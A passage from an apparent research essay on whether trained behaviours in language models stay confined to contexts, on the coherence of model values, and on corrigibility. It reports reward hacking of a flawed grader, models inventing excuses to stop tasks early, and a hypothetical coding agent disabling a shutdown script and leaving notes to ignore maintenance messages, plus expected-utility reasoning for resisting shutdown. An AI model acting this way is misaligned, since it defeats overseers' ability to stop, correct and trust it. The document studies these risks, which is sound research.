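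Another of the team's experiments, which used inoculation prompting, is harder to explain that way. This method adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem expected, so that the model will not behave that way once the instruction is removed. The researchers took data that had taught GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler when a question demanded an unusual answer format, and retrained the model on it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the retrained models almost never used the name when given the unusual format without a system prompt. Restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%.

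The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A system that took its goal from the prompt's meaning should have treated the two instructions differently. But the rates varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so wording does not always outweigh meaning.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model no reward to pursue, so they are much weaker evidence about whether RL produces a desire for reward than they are that behaviour can depend on cues.

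### Goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how RL gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI used a system prompt describing a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The reward used to train this personality was higher on average for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

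Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between their rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. The averages alone would suggest that the habit had stayed largely in the Nerdy context, because the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

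Both findings can be true because two rates can grow by the same factor without changing the ratio between them. Suppose 100,000 ordinary responses contain one goblin and 100,000 Nerdy responses contain 78. If training triples both rates, the numbers become 3 and 234, and the ratio is still 78 to 1. Ordinary responses are 39 times as common as Nerdy ones, so they would contain a third of the extra goblins. This calculation combines figures from ChatGPT's users with a trend that OpenAI measured during training, so it illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size.

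Equal proportional growth also suggests that the reward barely distinguished between the two contexts. Tripling a small probability adds the same amount to its logarithm whatever its starting value, so under the formula for how an update spreads, reward under the Nerdy prompt affected ordinary responses almost as strongly as Nerdy ones. Something else must then explain most of the 78-to-1 gap. The Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose that personality may talk more about fantasy. The concentration of goblins is therefore weaker evidence of a separate, trained subpolicy than it first appears.

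The leakage fits a shared tendency that reward strengthened in one context and the model carried into others. The shard account allows this when contexts use the same computations. The leakage is also hard to explain as the pursuit of a high score, because a system with that aim could detect whether the Nerdy prompt was present and would have no reason to mention goblins when it was absent. It doesn't look like the result of a goal-conditioned policy either, since ordinary users had not asked for goblins.

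### How well the cue separates the data

The cases differ in how clearly the training data linked a behaviour to a cue. In the recipe mixture, fish appeared in every poisonous recipe and in no safe one. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested whether this kind of separation causes the conditional misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and added general requests with good answers, equal to 20% of the original set.

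In their method, half of the added examples include a sentence about the user's situation, copied from the prompts in the fine-tuning set. To give an invented example, the prompt might be "I look after the computers at a dental practice. How long should I boil an egg?", and the answer would be sensible advice about eggs. The model thus sees a good answer in the same context as the bad advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when a general question followed a sentence from the relevant field.

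| What the researchers added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| General examples, half of them duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the fine-tuning prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Duplicating the good examples made little difference, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Even sentences about everyday matters closed about three-quarters of the gap between duplicates and the full method. The model still gave bad advice on at least 92.9% of requests within the field it was trained on. The behaviour was confined more tightly because the model had learned to respond to the request instead of the surrounding context.

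This is direct evidence that the separation matters, though it comes from one fairly small model and a single judge. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) supports it with a privacy task. Adding about 50 good examples from the affected domain to a training set of 1,000 brought misbehaviour back down to the original model's rate, while general alignment data left it high. Murray and colleagues' real inventions worked the same way, by pairing the suspicious format with correct answers.

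A clear correlation does not always reduce accuracy, however. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained 162 models on data in which an irrelevant pattern accompanied correct answers in either 10% or 90% of cases. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, particularly when nearly every correct answer to questions about a document was "no answer". On mathematics, it was about the same or slightly higher in several set-ups. They measured accuracy, not whether the models used the pattern, so some models may have learned it without becoming less accurate.

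A cue can also be present throughout training without the behaviour becoming tied to it. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) examined defences that are applied while a model is trained on an unwanted trait and removed afterwards. When the cue was a random vector, 98% of the trait remained, which suggests that the model does not simply attach the trait to whatever cue is present. The study did find some dependence on context, since changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the trait that had survived the successful defences.

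### Whether the mixture shows the behaviour's absence

If every training example has the same system prompt, a model can fit the data equally well by changing its behaviour only under that prompt or under all prompts. Adding examples that have a different prompt and lack the behaviour would rule out the broader change. To test this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In some runs, they also trained on ordinary answers that the original model had given without a system prompt.

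| Model | Replayed ordinary answers | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.7% | 5.4% |

Replay nearly eliminated the leakage and left the trained behaviour intact. Leakage also fell on prompts that did not appear in the replayed data. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of insecure code and chat data, the chat examples likewise taught GPT-4o not to misbehave on ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of them after training on insecure code alone, but to fewer than 0.4% when chat data made up as little as a tenth of the mixture.

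Without such examples, the amount of leakage depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the network's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts generally stayed more confined to them, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

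The researchers then changed the distance to test whether it had a causal effect. They first used 8,000 unrelated web texts to train a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then trained it on a target behaviour under that prompt. The first step eliminated a gap in reward hacking, which was otherwise 18.5 percentage points more common under the Playful Mentor prompt than under others. For goblins, the gap narrowed only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance is one influence among several.

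The large goblin gap can be consistent with OpenAI's finding, even though the Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, because Zhao and colleagues measured leakage in percentage points and OpenAI measured proportional growth. A rise from one goblin to three in 100,000 responses would be too small to notice in percentage points, even though the rate had tripled.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with RL to solve programming problems under a "Programmer" prompt. The grader wrongly accepted a test that the model had written itself, even an empty one. After ordinary RL, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade such exploits.

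That could be a leaked habit, or the system might have ignored the ban because it wanted a high score, since the tasks were of the same kind and the trick would earn the same reward. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers penalised changes in how the model behaved with no system prompt, exploitation fell to 0.2% or less everywhere, including under the training prompt. In RL, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the penalty appears to have stopped the model from developing the behaviour at all, so this result is not evidence that replay can confine the behaviour to the training context.

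### When outputs return as training data

A behaviour rewarded in only one context can spread to others if the model's outputs are reused as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which reward makes the model mention goblins in more of its answers, and some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Goblins became more common again in that model, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

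How far the goblin habit spreads depends largely on whether the reused answers keep their original prompt. Answers stored with the Nerdy prompt would mainly strengthen the association between that prompt and goblins, whereas answers stored without it would teach the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not report whether the prompt was kept.

In the closest experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it further under other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This shows that training in the ordinary context can stop the effects of later training from staying within the prompt used for it. However, the goblin examples did not come from earlier rewarded outputs, so the experiment did not test the loop in which rewarded outputs become training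 examples.

OpenAI's remedy will not isolate the loop's effect either, because it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. A proper test would keep the Nerdy reward and train two otherwise identical successors, one on the unfiltered reused answers and one on the same answers with mentions of goblins filtered out. If such mentions spread equally in both models, reuse would not be necessary for the leakage.

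## Whether context-specific policies last, and what they imply for shutdown

Most of the models in which a behaviour depended on a fish recipe or a system prompt were answering single questions. In a system that works for days, remembers what it did and can examine its own habits, behaviours may not stay so separate. If those behaviours merge as systems become more capable, tests on today's models will be a poor guide to how later ones respond to an order to stop.

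### Why a bundle might merge

Shard theory itself allows that context-specific policies may not last. The fifth of LawrenceC's nine theses holds that "agentic" shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in every context, will eventually take control. For example, if a shopper avoids the sweets aisle out of concern for her health, nothing reinforces her desire for sweets, while her concern for health keeps getting stronger.

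In a simple model, a habit loses a fraction δ of its strength each day and gains r each time it earns reward, which happens f times a day. Its strength settles at rf/δ, so an agent that cuts f to a tenth also cuts the habit's eventual strength to a tenth. In a neural network, regularisation could cause this decay, and LawrenceC suggests that it may speed up the process by removing circuits the network no longer needs.

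This mechanism requires an agent that can choose its own situations. In ordinary RL on a language model, developers choose the prompts, so a goal-directed tendency cannot stop mathematics prompts from arriving and strengthening mathematical habits. The mechanism has more scope within a long task, where the model decides whether to search the web, write code or ask the user. LawrenceC expects agents to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, but is unsure whether some shards would come to dominate or the shards would merge.

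Long tasks can also bring habits into conflict. A coding agent may have a habit of adding log messages when it looks for a bug and a habit of deleting clutter when it tidies a file. Each can earn reward on separate short tasks. On a job that calls for both, each can undo the other's work, and if the agent gets a single reward at the end, training favours whatever resolves the conflict.

The third pressure is reflection, which Ruthenis expects to merge habits into a common goal. Reflection should matter more for systems that keep notes between tasks.

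### Keeping several values and bargaining

An agent that notices conflicts among its values does not need to replace them with a single formula. Someone who values time with family would gain little from first spending years working out what each hour is worth. The formula might also omit something the person cares about, so adopting it would be risky by that person's own standards. An AI system that wanted a successor with the same values could copy its own weights without needing a formula.

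The counterargument is that this caution makes sense only while values are hard to translate into a utility function. A superintelligent system might make that translation without error, and would then have no reason to keep its values separate if an explicit objective worked better. Nobody can yet test systems at that level of ability. Until systems reach it, they could keep their values separate and compromise between them when they conflict.

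### A loss that depends on what carries over

A common argument for merging is that inconsistent preferences are expensive. Suppose an agent holds a voucher for one of two goods, A or B, and will redeem it at the weekend. At work it prefers A and will pay one token to swap B for A. At home it prefers B and will pay one token to swap back. It starts on Monday morning with B, and a trader offers it both swaps every weekday.

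| Arrangement | Tokens paid by Friday night | Final holding |
|---|---|---|
| One voucher, carried between work and home | 10 | B, as at the start |
| A separate voucher in each place, both for B at first | 1 | A at work, B at home |
| One voucher, and a rule never to reverse a swap | 1 | A |

A Dutch book is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions it among the risks of giving AI systems unstable preferences. Here the agent keeps losing only if the voucher carries over between contexts. If each context has a separate voucher, the agent pays once, even though its preferences still conflict.

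The example also assumes that only what the agent holds at the end matters. If A were a headset and B a loudspeaker, an agent that used them every day might want A at work and B at home. It would then have spent the ten tokens to get what it wanted. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) identify the general problem that observers must decide how finely to describe a goal before they can say whether an agent pursues it, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

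Bargaining can stop the loss. Suppose A is worth 3 more than B by the agent's values at work, and B is worth 2 more than A by its values at home. A bargain that gives weight λ to work and 1 − λ to home chooses A when

3λ > 2(1 − λ), or λ > 0.4.

An agent that keeps this bargain in both contexts makes this choice as if it had a single objective. It can still follow separate values where nothing carries over between them.

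Separate conversations with a chat assistant that has no memory are like separate vouchers, while a coding agent's files are more like the single voucher, because changes it makes to them in one context are still there in the next. The pressure to merge should therefore be strongest in long-running agents, and over things that persist, such as files, money and memory.

### Consistent rankings in one setting

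The best-known evidence that language models have unified values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, with each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

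P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, a single ranking describes the model's answers well.

The predictions improved as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with 25% for random choices. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

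This is good evidence against the idea that models' answers are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence against context-specific policies, because nearly all the comparisons used the same bare question. A bundle of policies could include one that answers such questions consistently. The researchers did vary wording, language and option labels, but the task stayed the same.

Another weakness was that the models never had to act on their choices. Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which included answering questions from Quora and starting on pieces of professional work. More capable models again showed fewer preference cycles, and their preferences were stronger. The researchers also mention a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. Having a model perform the chosen task makes its preference more credible, but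 doesn't show whether it would choose the same way in a different kind of job.

### The same choices in other settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models choose between every pair of 50 outcomes, which covered human lives, money, animals, AI capabilities, world events and the model's own fate. The models chose either in response to the question alone or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason for up to 768 tokens before each one.

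The overall order barely changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the changes were greater for animals and human lives than for world events such as nuclear war. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one in another, also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

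That last figure probably understates how stable the values are. It compares the two most extreme of five estimates, and the typical ratio between two contexts was 1.55. The scale also sets "no change" at zero, so a small shift in the utility of an outcome near zero can multiply its exchange rate with everything else. For example, a shift from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the rate.

Random variation does not explain the shifts, at least for one model. In a related experiment on country rankings, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of its answers.

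When the model writes a video script, it speaks as the user, so a different answer may reflect its guess about what that user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preferences from changes in what the model thinks the user expects. The result therefore fits a goal-conditioned policy as well as a bundle of context-specific policies. A system with one fixed objective could also give different answers if it treated the choices as part of the writing rather than as decisions about the world.

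A model's numerical judgements can fail to fit a single utility function even when the context stays the same. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

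A consistent ranking may also have no effect on how a model performs a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then presented writing and translation tasks to the models as competitions, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

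| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could write better when urged to, so a limit on their ability does not fully explain the first result. They also wrote worse for a harmful cause, so they did not ignore the stakes altogether. They may have doubted that a sponsor existed, or cared too little about the difference between two outcomes. Still, an agent that pursued the fitted utilities everywhere should have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. The rankings look more like a stable way of answering one type of question than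 an aim that directs all the model's work.

### Errors that vary between attempts

A different test of coherence starts from mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They run a model on the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance, and incoherence = variance / error.

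Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option, and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence.

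Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate each step an optimiser takes towards the minimum of a simple function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

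Critics dispute this conclusion more than the measurements. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that no result from the experiments could support claims about future alignment. A commenter on RobertM's post finds it odd to say that agents become less coherent as they become more capable, when the industry is trying to keep them coherent over ever longer tasks. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

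The arithmetic supports RobertM's first objection. If a model passes a single software test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. When a model improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 90%, its measured incoherence more than quadruples. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors while becoming more incoherent by their measure.

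*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not establish that longer reasoning makes models more incoherent. Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, since models tend to reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Length may still be a symptom of uncertainty rather than its cause.

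The larger problem is that the experiment repeats the same task and does not compare contexts, so its incoherence score doesn't show whether a network has one objective or many context-specific policies. A network that always gave the wrong answer after one cue and the right answer after another would score 0, although its behaviour clearly depends on context. A student who wants only top marks has a single aim, but she would score high if she guessed on the hardest questions.

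Context-specific policies don't guarantee safety either. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the study, that the ability a system can use to pursue a goal is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with 100 units of ability that applies a fifth of them coherently can use 20 units to pursue its goal, while a system with 20 units that applies four-fifths of them coherently can use only 16.

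### Why a coherent agent would resist shutdown

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, start from the problem that rational agents have an incentive by default to resist both. Suppose an agent expects its goal to reach value V if it keeps running and V₀ if people switch it off. It can resist at a cost k, which raises its chance of continuing by Δq. An agent that maximises expected utility resists when

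Δq · (V − V₀) > k.

Suppose an agent values finishing a project at 10 and stopping at 0, and a workaround that uses up 1 unit of value raises its chance of continuing from 20% to 90%. The workaround adds 7 in expected value and loses 1, so the agent has reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or want power. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the paper's results follow directly from expected utility maximisation, without special assumptions about shutdown.

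Rewarding the agent for shutting down leaves it with a reason to prevent shutdown if the reward is below 10 in this example, and gives it a reason to cause shutdown if the reward is above 10. Soares and colleagues looked for utility functions that avoid both incentives and also make the agent pass on the shutdown behaviour to any new system it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. One approach, utility indifference, sets the reward at exactly 10, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the decision. But the agent then has no reason to keep the shutdown button working, and might let it break if maintaining it took even a few resources.

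A coherent system does not necessarily resist shutdown, because V − V₀ depends on its goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers systems whose final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off switch if it could, whereas a system with the goal of making paperclips would try to keep running. A single objective that favoured accepting correction would be reassuring because it would apply in every context, but it is hard to specify such an objective and to train a system that has it.

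The argument assumes that the same V governs every context, including the one in which the order to stop arrives. A bundle would deny that premise. Its version of the condition is

Δq · (V_c − V₀,c) > k,

where c is the current context. The order is itself part of the context and may activate a habit of complying. The values that were driving the project may then have little influence, or the system may not compare outcomes at all. No single aim need oppose shutdown everywhere. By the same reasoning, however, a habit of complying in one context gives no guarantee of compliance in another.

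Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence about how models evaluate correction. They took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred one to the other, and described a future in which that preference had reversed. They then measured the correlation between the size of the reversal and how much the model valued that future. A lower correlation means the model gives less value to futures that reverse its stronger preferences. The correlation fell as models became larger, as the argument about coherent agents predicts.

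The researchers caution that this does not show current models resisting intervention. It measures their opinions about a change of values when the question is asked without any context. Context can affect such opinions. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. But three of the five models ranked outcomes concerning their own fate identically in all contexts.

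### Stopping a chat assistant and a coding agent

If a chat assistant stops halfway through a long explanation when a user tells it to, that does little to show whether it is a bundle of context-specific policies or a system that seeks a high score. Training probably included many requests like this, so a bundle should have learned to comply. A score-seeking system also has little reason to refuse, because ignoring the user would probably lower its score and it has no unfinished project to protect.

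Now suppose a coding agent has spent two days moving a company's database. The order to stop comes as a line in a maintenance log, which lists a script scheduled to end all agent processes at 18:00. On the bundle account, the log may not activate the agent's habit of obeying users. The agent may instead treat the script like a stuck process or another technical obstacle that training rewarded it for removing, and disable it without any aim of preserving itself. If its supervisor sent the same order as an ordinary message, the agent might comply at once.

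An agent with a single aim that required finishing the migration would have a reason to disable the script in either case. Its decision should depend on its chance of success and the likely penalty, and the form of the order should matter only if it changed the agent's estimate of either. Researchers could compare the two accounts by varying the channel an order comes through while keeping its content, its authority and the agent's ability to resist the same.

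Current coding agents do not always keep working until a task is done. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written by a researcher who works mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that invent nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This is one person's experience with difficult tasks, and it is hard to tell whether the models believe the excuses. It still suggests a problem for shutdown tests, since an agent that readily gives up may stop when told to without having learned to accept correction.

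Those who find a bundle of context-specific policies reassuring can point out that people can repeat a failed shutdown order. Suppose the system lacks the habit of stopping in 1% of contexts. Two orders given in unrelated contexts would then both fail only once in 10,000 cases. If there is instead a 1% chance that the system has a single aim that defeats every shutdown attempt, both orders would fail once in 100 cases, because the same aim would defeat both.

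However, the two failures may not be independent. An agent that disables the script at 18:00 has also disabled it for every later context. It might also leave a note in its memory to ignore maintenance messages, which other copies of the agent might read. As with the voucher, the effects of one lapse can persist into contexts where the agent would otherwise have complied. Long tasks make such lapses more harmful, and they are also the tasks most likely to push the agent's separate habits towards a common aim.

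Developers could include orders to stop in every kind of training task, much as replaying ordinary answers helped to confine the goblin habit to its prompt. If a model learned to accept shutdown alongside many different cues, its acceptance should depend less on any one of them. Critics can answer that no training set covers every context, and that tests without the right cue can miss conditional misalignment. A system with a single aim that conflicts with shutdown might also comply in training to avoid being changed. Testers would therefore need to interrupt a coding agent through several channels at different stages of real work, then check that the shutdown script still ran and that the agent's notes contained nothing that would make the next shutdown order fail.
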